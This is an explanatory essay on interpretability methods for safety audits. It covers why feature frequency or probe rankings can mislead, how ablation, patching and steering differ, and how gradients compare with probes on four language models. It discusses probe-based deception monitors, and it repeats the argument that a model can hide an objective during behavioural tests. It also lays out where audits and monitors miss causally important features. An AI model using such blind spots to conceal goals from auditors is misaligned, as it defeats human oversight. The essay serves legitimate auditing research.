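# Feature prevalence and causal effect in neural networks: which structural measures mislead safety audits, and why

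## The question, and the terms needed to ask it

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Much of the work is deciding which internal parts matter for a given behaviour, and researchers do this in two ways. One is to measure properties of a part without disturbing the network, such as how often the part is active, how large its weights are, or how well its activity predicts the behaviour. Numbers obtained this way are structural measures. The other is to delete or change the part and check whether the output changes.

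Observing a network's activity is easy, and researchers have done a lot of it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers between 2016 and 2019 built a rich catalogue of the information present in networks' activity, and warns that the field still has to be careful about what it concludes from that presence. The warning matters most for safety audits, which examine a model for dangerous or deceptive dispositions. An auditor who looks inside a model will often start from a ranked list of features and has to decide how much to rely on the ranking.

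Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give a small example of a misleading ranking. Given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight language model from Google, assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word. A statistical method had picked out 39 internal features whose activity varies with the model's success at naming a country's language. Deleting the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", to 0.353, while deleting the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

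The first deletion was large enough to notice, since it changed the model's internal state four times as much as the second did. Deleting the 23rd-ranked feature raised the probability of the right answer, so that feature had been suppressing it.

Guo and colleagues chose this single example after seeing their overall results, using a rule that admitted only cases where selecting features by estimated effect had beaten selecting them by the statistical ranking. Neither deletion changed the model's top answer. With "Most people in Lebanon speak", the order is the same but the gap is smaller. "Arabic" stays at 0.448 after the first deletion and rises to 0.462 after the second. The example shows that a feature's rank can fail to match its effect, but evidence of how often this happens has to come from elsewhere, including the theorem and the measurements on four models in the rest of the paper.

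### From tokens to latents

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position, it keeps a long list of numbers, called a vector, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. This running vector is called the residual stream, written *h* here. The layers contain attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions, and blocks of neurons, which are simple units that each compute a single number, called an activation, from the vector. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

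A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own processing, that some pattern of internal activity represents, such as the text being in French or a name having already come up. Most neurons don't stand for just one feature. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction spread across many neurons, which is called superposition. A single neuron then responds to several unrelated features.

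Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the usual attempt to undo this. An SAE is a separate network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them:

*h* = *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *e*

Each entry in the dictionary is a latent. Latent *j* has a fixed direction *d*ⱼ and, for each token, an activation *a*ⱼ. On any given token, nearly all latents have an activation of zero. The last term, *e*, is the error, the part the sum does not capture. The features in the Turkish example were latents 102779 and 99439 in a dictionary of more than a hundred thousand.

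A latent is an entry in a trained dictionary, and it may not match a feature of the model. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that many different sparse dictionaries can reach similar scores on the training objective, so a low error doesn't establish that a particular dictionary matches the model's features.

Two common structural measures are activation frequency and decodability. Activation frequency is the share of tokens in a stated body of text on which a neuron or latent is active. Decodability is how accurately a probe can recover a property from the activations. A probe is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum of the activations, that researchers train to predict the property, such as whether a sentence is true or whether the model is about to refuse. Training a probe does not change the model or its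 output.

### Ablation, patching and steering

To ablate a latent is to take its contribution out of the residual stream and let the rest of the model run on what remains:

*h* ← *h* − *a d*

Here *a* is the latent's activation on that token and *d* is its direction. The other latents and the error term stay in place. Guo and colleagues did this at every position in the prompt except the first. Mean-ablation is a gentler variant that sets the activation to its average *r* over some dataset, removing only (*a* − *r*)*d*. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) call mean-ablation slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning for an activation.

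If *a* is zero in the formula, ablation subtracts nothing. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) matched 22 known features to the SAE latents that resembled them most, once for a good SAE and once for a degraded one. In the degraded SAE, 17 of the 22 matched latents never fired when their feature was present on its own, so ablating them had an effect of exactly zero. One of the 17 had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to its feature, above the 0.90 threshold for counting the feature as recovered. The good SAE also had two matched latents that never fired under this condition, both with a cosine similarity above 0.9999.

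Ablation also needs a readout, some number that registers whether the output moved. Guo and colleagues used the log-probability of the right answer. A more general choice is the KL divergence, which compares the whole next-token distribution before the intervention, *P*, with the distribution after it, *Q*:

KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*t*) ln[*P*(*t*) / *Q*(*t*)]

The sum runs over all tokens *t*, and the result is in nats. It is zero if nothing changed. If we group all tokens other than "Turkish" together and apply the formula to the published probabilities, ablating the 23rd-ranked latent gives about 0.006 nats, and ablating the top-ranked one gives about 0.00003. Both figures are lower bounds, because grouping tokens can only hide change. Ablating the top-ranked latent might shift probability among the other tokens without changing the probability of "Turkish". The full KL divergence would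 include that shift, so a finding of no effect applies only to the quantity measured.

Activation patching replaces a model's activation on one input with the corresponding activation from a different input. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with two prompts and three runs. The researcher first runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it answers with "Paris", and saves its activations. The second prompt is "The Colosseum is in", which the model answers with "Rome". In the third run, the researcher repeats the Colosseum prompt but overwrites the activation at one layer and position with the one saved from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts toward "Paris", that activation carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks. If the answer doesn't change, the information was somewhere else.

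Patching gives the researcher more control than ablation. An activation in the Colosseum prompt encodes that the text is English, that it is about a place, and that the place is the Colosseum. Ablation removes all of this information. Patching changes only what differs between the two prompts, so the researcher can choose what to test by choosing the pair. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using an Italian version of the sentence to find where the model represents the language, and "The Louvre is in" to find where it represents the landmark. However, patching cannot detect a component that is unaffected by the change, however much the answer depends on it.

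Steering adds a direction, whereas ablation removes one. The update is *h* ← *h* + α*d*, where α sets the strength. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas a model can adopt, relied on steering because, in a preliminary check, ablating a single latent rarely changed a behaviour that the researchers already knew it was tied to. Several latents can carry the same behaviour, and removing one leaves the others in place. Steering avoids this problem, but it tests something different from ablation.

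### Necessary and sufficient

A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if its presence is enough to produce the behaviour. Roughly, ablation tests necessity and steering tests sufficiency. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states more carefully that ablation suggests necessity on a distribution of inputs and steering suggests sufficiency in a context.

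Patching can test either, depending on its direction. Take a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted one, on which it doesn't. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run (noising) asks whether the behaviour needs that activation. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run (denoising) asks whether the activation is enough to restore the behaviour. These sound like mirror images, and they aren't. Heimersheim and Nanda show why with a circuit of two components, A and B, that feed a third:

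| How the third component works | Corrupt A alone in the clean run | Restore A alone in the corrupted run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It needs both A and B | Behaviour breaks | No effect |
| It needs either A or B | No effect | Behaviour returns |

In the second row, A is sufficient but not necessary. A researcher who removes components only one at a time will see no effect from removing either A or B, and may conclude that neither is involved. This can happen in trained transformers, which contain backup heads that take over when the usual ones stop working.

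Showing that a component is sufficient can also mislead. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps: an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the model's score for "Prize". Restoring the neuron's output is enough to restore the answer. But the restored value comes from a clean run in which the head had already copied "Nobel", so we learn very little about where the computation happens from the neuron's sufficiency.

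Real features often fall in between. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examined GPT-2, a small, much-studied model, on sentences in which one named person gives something to another and the model must predict the recipient's name. Some latents fire for particular recipients. Ablating one lowered the model's preference for the right name by 0.67 logits on average when that latent's name was correct, and had essentially no effect otherwise. The paper calls these latents "contributory rather than necessary" because the network has redundant routes to the answer.

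A stricter way to test whether a whole proposed circuit is sufficient is to set everything else to zero and check whether the behaviour survives, as *Retrieval and competition* (2026) did in a model of proteins. The result of any test applies only to the inputs and interventions that were tried. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) stresses this limit, partly because a patch can produce the answer through a route that the model never uses on its own. Joshi and colleagues go further, arguing that necessity for a particular input is a claim about what would have happened otherwise, which average effects over a set of prompts don't settle.

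### The inference from rank to effect

With these terms the reasoning that went wrong in the Turkish example can be written out.

1. The measure ranks this feature high.
2. Features that rank high on the measure are features the output depends on.
3. So the output depends on this feature.

The first premise only requires reading a number correctly and is seldom in doubt, so the argument's soundness usually depends on the second. The second premise is an empirical generalisation about a single measure. Activation frequency may predict causal effect even if weight size or probe accuracy does not, and vice versa, so each measure needs its own test against interventions.

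The premise sometimes holds when tested. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) selected latents associated with particular tasks that a model learns from examples in its prompt, then ablated each selected set. Accuracy fell in all 12 combinations of task and SAE type, by 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points. Ablating the same number of other latents, matched for how often and how strongly they fire, did less damage. The premise failed in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), which studied a recurrent network built for reasoning tasks. Ablating the top-ranked SAE latents disrupted the model about as much as ablating randomly chosen ones.

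In that second result, the top-ranked latents mattered, but so did the rest, and the ranking did not indicate which mattered more. Without the random controls, the result would have looked like a success. A drop in performance after ablating highly ranked features is therefore weak support for premise 2 until someone has ablated lower-ranked features too.

People also tend to make the mirror inference, without stating it, that a feature can be ignored because it ranks low. Anyone who inspects only the top twenty latents has made it. This inference doesn't follow from premise 2. It needs a separate premise, that the features the output depends on rank high. A measure could satisfy either premise and fail the other. For example, every feature at the top of the list might matter while half of the features that matter rank at the bottom. The Turkish example counts against both inferences, but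 only mildly against the second, since a feature ranked 23rd out of 39 is still on a shortlist drawn from an enormous dictionary.

### Three claims an audit can make

How much this should concern an auditor depends on what the audit is meant to establish. The aim may be detection (this signal accompanies the behaviour), explanation (this signal produces the behaviour) or clearance (nothing here produces the behaviour). The first two already correspond to separate lines of work at Anthropic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) lists both monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour.

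Detection can rest on correlation. Suppose a model's internal state contains a by-product of deception that no later layer uses. A probe that reads this by-product is still a good detector, provided the by-product and deception keep occurring together on the inputs the probe will face. The main weakness of such a detector is that a change in the inputs can break the correlation without warning. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that reads SAE latents and predicts whether the agent needs a tool and how risky the call is. To find out what the monitor relies on, the procedure zeroes its top-ranked latents and runs the probe again. The paper states that this is evidence about the monitor, and that learning what causes the agent's own choice would require interventions while the agent is generating its answer.

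Correlation is not enough for an explanation, because other causal arrangements would produce the same correlation. Joshi and colleagues use refusal as their example. If activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse, refusal is decodable at that layer, but an earlier layer may represent something else that drives both the activations and the refusal. Only changing the activations can test whether they affect refusal, and even a successful change supports only the claim that "intervening here changes refusal under tested conditions". In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, the same group judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence.

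Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, give an example of evidence for an explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an earlier Anthropic model, correctly answered 129 out of 129 two-way multiple-choice questions. When the researchers added a sentence to each question suggesting that the user meant harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%. They traced the drop to a single refusal feature that kept attention heads from attending to the right answer. If this explanation was right, steering against the feature should restore accuracy, and doing so raised it to 93%. The test could have failed, although it doesn't show whether some other intervention would have worked as well.

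Clearance is much harder, and it is what people most want from an audit. Anthropic makes a claim of this type in its *Risk Report* (2026), where it calls unknown severe and pervasive misalignment in its models "very unlikely". Its argument draws on experience with earlier models, the training process and an alignment assessment, and it lists as one limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) find that regulators increasingly ask for evidence that hidden objectives are absent. They argue that behavioural tests can't supply this evidence, because a model that hides an objective during the test leaves the same record as a model with no hidden objective. They want regulators to be able to use probes and activation patching as well.

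Inspecting a model's internals does add evidence, but a low rank on a structural measure rules out a feature only if the mirror inference holds for that measure. Ablating features one by one isn't enough either, because if two latents can each produce the behaviour alone, neither will appear to matter. Testing latents in pairs would catch that case, but a dictionary of a hundred thousand latents has about five billion pairs. Ablation also misses any feature the dictionary left out. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists, among the assumptions behind causal claims from SAEs, that the dictionary captures every feature with a causal role. When researchers ablate a latent and keep the error term *e*, as Guo and colleagues do, anything the dictionary missed is added back into the model's activations.

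## Why how common a feature is does not fix how much it matters

A low activation frequency is a poor reason to ignore a latent, as simple arithmetic shows. Ablating a latent changes nothing on tokens where its activation is zero, so over any body of text

average effect = activation frequency × conditional effect

where the conditional effect is the average change in the output on the tokens where the latent is active. The equation is exact, provided that any change an ablation causes at later tokens counts towards the token where the latent fired. Knowing the frequency tells us nothing about the other factor.

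Here are two invented latents, with effects in nats of KL divergence:

| | Latent A | Latent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activation frequency | 20% of tokens | 1 token in 50,000 |
| Conditional effect | 0.0005 nats | 2 nats |
| Average effect | 0.0001 nats | 0.00004 nats |
| Expected firings in 10,000 tokens | 2,000 | 0.2 |

A's average effect is 2.5 times B's, but its conditional effect is only 1/4,000 of B's. A change of 0.0005 nats is about enough to move a token's probability from 50% to 51.6%, while a change of 2 nats can cut the probability of a nearly certain token to about 14%.

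If tokens are independent, the chance that B never fires in an audit corpus of 10,000 tokens is (1 − 1/50,000)^10,000, or about 82%. A latent for some topic would fire in bursts, which raises the chance of missing it. If B fired five times in each passage where it appeared, at the same overall frequency, that chance would be about 96%.

### Which number answers which question

The average effect shows how much removing a latent would affect ordinary output, which is useful when deciding what a compressed copy of the model could drop. By that measure, A matters more than B. But if an auditor wants to explain one alarming output, and B fired on the token in question, the conditional effect is the better guide to B's effect on that token, because how often B fires elsewhere is irrelevant.

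Clearance also requires measuring conditional effects and accounting for what the corpus could have missed. If a latent never fires in 10,000 tokens, the auditor can be 95% confident only that its frequency is below about 3 in 10,000, and that bound is 15 times B's frequency. The auditor would need about 150,000 tokens for a 95% chance of seeing B fire even once. Over a billion similar tokens in deployment, B would fire about 20,000 times.

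Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, study the same problem for whole behaviours. A model may respond safely throughout a small test and still reveal dangerous information when it receives billions of requests. They estimate the probability that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour, and find that the largest of these probabilities, which an average would dilute, grow predictably with the number of queries. They can therefore forecast behaviour for up to a thousand times as many queries as they tested.

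Frequency also depends on the corpus, so a feature's average effect can change without any change to the model. If the auditor switched to text on B's topic and B fired on 1 token in 100, B's average effect would be 0.02 nats, or 200 times A's, assuming A's frequency and both features' conditional effects stayed the same.

The conditional effect is an average, so it can hide large differences between firings. B's 2 nats could be 1 nat on nine firings out of ten and 11 nats on the tenth. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, ablated latents of two small Gemma models at up to six of the tokens on which each one fired. The choice of token accounted for 67.4% of the variance in the measured effect, more than the choice of latent, the choice of dictionary and their interaction combined. The token's position in the text and the strength of the activation explained almost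 none of that variance. An auditor whose corpus contains only one firing of B may therefore measure an effect far from the average.

Frequency and conditional effect could still be correlated in trained models, but this has to be measured. The measurement is complicated because ablating a frequent latent tends to be a bigger edit. Noël reports a median edit size of 14.76 for the most frequent tenth of latents and 3.60 for the rarest tenth. Some evidence also suggests that whether a latent fires is a poor guide to whether it has any effect. In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) compared small and large dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B. The number of latents that fired on more than 1 token in 10,000 grew 15.6-fold, but the number whose estimated effect passed a fixed threshold grew only 4.35-fold.

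### What observation leaves open

Frequency is one of the crudest statistics an auditor could compute from recorded activations. Perhaps an auditor could use a better one, such as the correlation between a latent's activation and the output, to determine the effect of an intervention without performing it.

How common a feature is does not generally determine how much it matters. The problem is identifiability, which Joshi and colleagues define as whether the available evidence rules out other values of the quantity one wants to know. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a 2022 theorem by Bareinboim and colleagues showing that, for almost all structural causal models (systems of equations in which each variable is computed from its causes), observational data do not determine what an intervention would do. Guo and colleagues prove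 a version for the statistics that researchers use to pick out SAE latents.

The idea fits in a tiny example. Suppose a model's internal state has two coordinates, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and we have run two prompts. On the first, the state is (0, 0) and the output score is 0. On the second, the state is (1, 0) and the score is 1. Each of these rules for computing the score fits both prompts perfectly:

- *F*(*x*) = *x*₁
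- *F*(*x*) = *x*₁ + 5*x*₂
- *F*(*x*) = *x*₁ − 5*x*₂

If we steer the model by adding 1 to the second coordinate, the score changes by 0 under the first rule, +5 under the second and −5 under the third. The three rules produce identical data on the two prompts, so we cannot use any statistic computed from that data to determine which rule is right.

The general proof has the same structure. Write *H* for the model's activations at every token position after the first, and *F*(*H*) for the output that the rest of the network computes from them. Let *V* be the set of directions that we can build by combining differences between observed activations. Take any direction ζ perpendicular to *V*, pick one observed activation *x*₀, and define a second possible network:

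*F*ζ(*x*) = *F*(*x*) + ζ · (*x* − *x*₀)

For every observed *x*, the difference *x* − *x*₀ lies in *V*, so the added term is zero and the two networks give the same outputs. Their responses to an intervention that adds *u* to the activations differ by exactly ζ · *u*. If any part of *u* lies outside *V*, we can choose ζ to make ζ · *u* any number. The observations therefore do not determine the size or sign of the effect. The same argument holds for an ablation, where the edit varies from prompt to prompt, with the average edit in place of *u*.

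In Guo and colleagues' experiments, nearly all of each edit lay outside *V*. They compared prompts only within groups that shared a task, an answer and a length in tokens, and no group in their evaluation data had more than eleven prompts. Eleven points can span at most ten directions, but the residual stream of these models has between 768 and 4,096 dimensions at each position. For steering, the median share of the edit outside the observed directions was above 99.9% in every model.

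That share reflects the small groups as well as the models. More prompts would widen *V*, and if the activations varied in every direction, the theorem would no longer apply, because it needs an unexplored direction. The theorem also assumes that any network obtained by adding a linear term to *F* could be the real one, and someone who knew more about the network might rule some of these out. An auditor with access to the weights can tell *F* from *F*ζ directly by computing the network's gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each coordinate of *H* changes.

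Guo and colleagues adapted this argument from work on image classifiers. In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) showed that widely used explanation methods can be manipulated, and concluded that such explanations can't prove that an algorithm decides fairly. They proposed keeping only the part of an explanation that points along directions in which the data vary. That makes sense for explaining a decision on real data, but not for steering or ablation, where the edit itself takes the model away from the data.

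Lin and Liu (2026), whose *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* supplied the list of assumptions behind SAE claims, examined ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section on identification assumptions. Five offered a validation score, such as faithfulness to the model's behaviour, as causal support without separating it from the assumptions that a causal claim needs. The sample was small and hand-picked, and only one person coded it, so we can't infer from these counts how common such practices are.

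### When a probe predicts 1 and the effect is 0

A correlation isn't measured in change in output per edit, so it must be converted into a prediction before it can be tested against the size of an intervention's effect. Guo and colleagues do this with a linear probe, a straight line fitted to predict the output from a latent's score. They multiply the line's slope by the average edit and compare the result with the attribution, a gradient-based estimate that multiplies each prompt's edit by that prompt's gradient and averages over prompts.

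Their simplest example has two internal coordinates that are always equal, *H* = (*X*, *X*). The output depends only on the second, so *F*(*x*) = *x*₂, while the probe uses only the first. Whenever the first coordinate is one unit higher, so is the output, so the probe's slope is 1. The probe therefore predicts that adding 1 to the first coordinate alone will raise the output by 1, but the true effect is 0 because the output doesn't depend on that coordinate.

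In the example, all the observed states lie on the diagonal line where the coordinates are equal, so the data establish only the effect of moving along that line. We can split the edit (1, 0) into (½, ½), which runs along the diagonal, and (½, −½), which runs at right angles to it. We can infer from the data that the first part raises the output by ½, but we can't infer the effect of the second. The second part lowers the output by ½ if the network uses the second coordinate and raises it by ½ if the network uses the first. The whole edit could therefore change the output by 0 or 1, or by some other amount if the network combines the coordinates another way.

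When several SAE latents share a concept and tend to fire together, a probe on one of them can make it look responsible for effects that the others produce.

### The three sources of disagreement

For a linear probe, Guo and colleagues show that the gap splits exactly into three terms:

probe's prediction − attribution = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit-gradient covariance

They give an example that isolates each term. The last column below is the average change in output from making each edit in full.

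| Activations | Output | Edit | Probe's prediction | Attribution | Actual change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 or 1, equally often | *x*³ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| (*X*, *X*) | *x*₂ | Add 1 to *x*₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 or 2, equally often | *x*²/4 | Set to 0 | −½ | −1 | −½ |

The Stein residual comes from curvature. In the first row, the probe fits a straight line through the points (−1, −1) and (1, 1) and gets a slope of 1. But the curve *x*³ has a gradient of 3 at both points and is nearly flat in between, where there are no data. The residual is therefore 1 − 3 = −2. It disappears if the output is a linear function of the activations, or if the activations follow a Gaussian distribution that varies in every direction, but latents that are zero on most tokens are far from Gaussian.

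The second row is the pair of equal coordinates, and the omitted-variable term accounts for its whole gap. Economists call this omitted-variable bias, in which a regression attributes to one variable the influence of another correlated with it. In a language model, the omitted variable may be at another token position. Guo and colleagues mostly used probes that read only the last token of the prompt. If a latent fires on "Turkey" and never on the last token, such a probe predicts that ablating the latent will have no effect, even if the answer depends on it.

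In the third row the edit is an ablation, so its size varies. It is −2 when the latent's activation is 2, and zero when the latent is inactive. The output's sensitivity is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. Multiplying the average edit by the average sensitivity gives −1 × ½ = −½. Multiplying them prompt by prompt and then averaging gives −1. The difference between the two results is the edit-gradient covariance. This covariance is always zero for steering with a fixed vector, because the edit doesn't vary.

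When a latent fires rarely, the covariance between its activation and the output's sensitivity to it can make up most of an ablation's attribution, because the average sensitivity comes almost entirely from tokens where ablation does nothing. Suppose the sensitivity is 2 on tokens where the latent fires and 0.1 everywhere else. If the latent fires on half of all tokens, the average sensitivity is 1.05, and the covariance is slightly smaller than the product of the average activation and average sensitivity. If it fires once in 50,000 tokens, the average sensitivity is about 0.1, and the covariance is about 19 times that product. An auditor who used only the averages would then miss about 95% of the attribution.

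For an edit at one position, the exact relationship is

|covariance term| / |product of averages| = |*r*| × CV(activation) × CV(sensitivity)

where *r* is the correlation between activation and sensitivity, and CV is the standard deviation divided by the size of the mean. For a latent that always fires with the same strength, CV(activation) is 2 at a frequency of 20% and about 224 at 1 in 50,000. A large value makes a dominant covariance possible without guaranteeing it. If the output were equally sensitive on every token, the covariance would be zero however rarely the latent fired.

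Among latents chosen by their statistical selection method, Guo and colleagues found that the covariance outweighed the product of averages in 17 to 52% of cases, depending on the model. Including it reversed the sign in 4 to 26%. They also selected latents that fired on the last token of at least a tenth of prompts and had the largest probe coefficients. Among these, the covariance dominated in only 3 to 4% of cases on the two Gemma models. This fits the rare-firing explanation, though the two sets of latents differ in other ways too.

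The table also shows that attribution can be inaccurate, even though it estimates the effect of the right intervention. In the third row, the probe's prediction for the full ablation is exactly right, while the attribution is off by a factor of two. The attribution uses the gradient at an activation of 2, which describes only small changes from 2, but the ablation takes the activation to 0.

### Tests on four models

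Guo and colleagues compared probes and gradients on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. For the main results, they used one SAE at one layer of each model. Their eleven tasks included recalling capitals and languages, finding antonyms, identifying who receives a gift in a sentence, and simple arithmetic. They selected latents on 7,063 prompts and measured effects on 1,755 others.

| Model | Attribution as a share of the probe coefficient (median) | Gradient has the right sign | Probe has the right sign | Latents the probe overlooks |
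| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% | 37% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% | 30% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% | 4% |

In the first column of results, which covers steering, the probe coefficient for the typical latent was 22 to 36 times as large as the attribution. Noise could inflate the coefficients, so Guo and colleagues simulated the case where the true coefficient equalled the attribution and only noise separated them. The median share of the coefficient matched by the attribution would then have been between 6.7% and 22.6%, and in every model all 20,000 simulated medians were above the observed one. The Llama figure is based on only 23 combinations of latent and task.

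Small steering experiments agreed with the attribution almost perfectly. For all 380 combinations chosen for their large probe coefficients, the attribution was closer than the coefficient to the measured response. But the steps were tiny, and the median change in the answer's probability was less than a tenth of a percent. A correct gradient should closely match the response to such small steps, so the result mainly confirms that the gradients were computed correctly and that the coefficients were far too large.

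Ablating latents one at a time is a more demanding test, because the researchers did not choose the size of the edit to suit the gradient. Among ablations that changed the output at all, the gradient predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97% of cases and the probe in 17 to 35%. The probe scored below the 50% expected from guessing because its failures include predictions of zero as well as wrong directions, and it predicts zero whenever the latent does not fire on the last token. The final column of the table shows the share of latents for which the probe predicted a negligible average change while the attribution was not negligible. Nearly all of these latents never fired on the last token.

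Reading every position might make the probe fairer, so Guo and colleagues averaged each latent's score or activation over the prompt. The share of overlooked latents fell to 2% or less. The averaged probes still overstated the attribution, typically by a factor of between 3 and 18, and differed from it in sign in 16 to 54% of cases. Reading only the last token therefore explains why latents were overlooked, but not most of the difference in size between the probes and the attribution.

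On some models, the gradient predicted the direction of an ablation's effect better than its size. Its predictions correlated with the actual effects at an average of 0.94 on GPT-2 and 0.97 on Llama, but only 0.60 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.57 on Gemma-2-9B. An auditor could use these estimates to shortlist features on any of the four models, but would need to run ablations on the Gemma models before quoting the size of an effect.

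The choice of method also changed which latents looked worth intervening on. Guo and colleagues used different rules to select sets of up to ten latents, then ablated each set on prompts not used to select it. In all 28 combinations of model and task, ablating the sets chosen by attribution changed the output more than ablating those chosen by correlation or by probe coefficient. Attribution also had the larger effect in 23 of the 28 when compared with FDFI, the statistical method that ranked the latents in the Turkish example. But FDFI did better on average on Gemma-2-2B, and the overall difference was too uncertain across tasks to show which of the two was better. An observational statistic can evidently be a decent way to find candidates even though it doesn't identify their effects.

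### Where the gradient stops working

Gradient attribution becomes less accurate as interventions get larger. When Guo and colleagues steered each latent by its maximum observed activation, the attribution was off by more than half its own size for 4 to 24% of the latents that FDFI had selected. When they steered by five times the maximum, the share rose to 65 to 74%. Attribution also became worse at finding the most influential latent. With steps of one standard deviation, it picked the latent with the strongest response in all 28 combinations of model and task. It did so in 16 combinations at the maximum activation and 5 at five times the maximum, where random choice would get about 3.

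Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace this kind of error to the rest of the network. Write δ for the edit. A gradient estimate ignores the output's curvature along δ, and the largest part of the error is

½ × δᵀ(second derivatives of the output)δ

We can't reliably read this curvature off the component being edited. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as that of individual neurons' activation functions, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimate with the activation functions' curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

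Zhang and Wang compute the network's curvature directly, which takes about three times as much computation as an ordinary gradient. In the ablation example with output *x*²/4, the gradient estimate for the prompt where the latent fires is −2. The second derivative is ½, so the correction is ½ × (−2)² × ½ = 1. The corrected estimate is −1, which matches the ablation's effect exactly. Real networks aren't quadratic and the correction can overshoot, so for large edits they split the path into several steps and correct each one. Using five steps cut the error on Llama-3.1-8B by up to 82%.

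The size of the correction relative to the original estimate also works as a reliability score. In the example, the correction is half the estimate, so the score is 0.5. A score near 1 means curvature could cancel the estimated effect or reverse its sign. Zhang and Wang tested this on components such as attention heads and neurons, and left SAE latents for later work.

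## How often a dictionary latent fires

The activation frequency of latent *j* on a corpus of *N* tokens is

*f*ⱼ = (number of tokens on which *a*ⱼ > τ) / *N*

where τ is the activation above which a latent counts as active. One pass over the corpus gives the frequency of every latent in the dictionary, so the measure is cheap. But the result depends on the corpus, the threshold and the dictionary as well as on the model.

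The measured firing rate depends on the corpus because a latent's firings can be very unevenly spread. Noël traced one latent that fired at 55 positions in one passage of 512 tokens and at none in another. An auditor who had only the first passage would conclude that the latent is active on more than a tenth of all tokens, while one who had only the second would conclude that it never fires.

The threshold is often zero, though *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (Miao, Cho and Ungar, 2026) sets it at 0.0001. SAEs also apply their own cut-offs. A JumpReLU dictionary learns a minimum activation for each latent and sets anything lower to zero. A TopK dictionary keeps only the *k* largest activations on each token, so whether one latent fires depends partly on how strongly the others activate.

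Converting a dictionary from one rule to the other can change what activation statistics reveal. LlamaScope's developers converted their public dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B from TopK to JumpReLU. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched LlamaScope for latents that respond to a single word. They found almost none using activation statistics, which they attribute to the conversion. Using the latents' directions, they found 2,872, all of which fired on their expected word at least once in about half a million tokens.

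For the average latent, the influence of the dictionary is simple arithmetic:

average frequency = (latents active per token) / (latents in the dictionary)

The released Gemma dictionaries that Noël examined range from 22 to 445 active latents per token. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents, those counts give average firing frequencies of 0.13% and 2.7%. Noël also compared six dictionaries for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B on the same text. The median latent fired at 31 positions in one and at 367 in another. A rule such as "ignore latents that fire on less than 0.1% of tokens" would therefore discard a much larger share of some dictionaries than of others.

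### When a latent is rarer than its concept

Auditors usually care about how common a concept is, but the latent that seems to stand for it may fire much less often than the concept appears. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) traced one cause to how SAEs are trained.

Every time the word "short" appears, so does a word that starts with S. Write *s* for the "starts with S" direction and *w* for the "short" direction, both of length 1 and at right angles, and suppose that the model's state on this word is *s* + *w*. SAE training commonly penalises the sum of the activations, to keep the number of active latents low. If all dictionary directions have length 1, there are two ways to reconstruct the state exactly:

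| Dictionary | What fires on "short" | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate latents | *s* with activation 1, *w* with activation 1 | 2 |
| Combined latent | (*s* + *w*)/√2 with activation √2 | 1.41 |

The combined latent gives a lower training loss, so training tends to produce it. The "starts with S" latent then fires on other S-words but not on "short". Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption and prove that it lowers the loss whenever one feature occurs only together with another.

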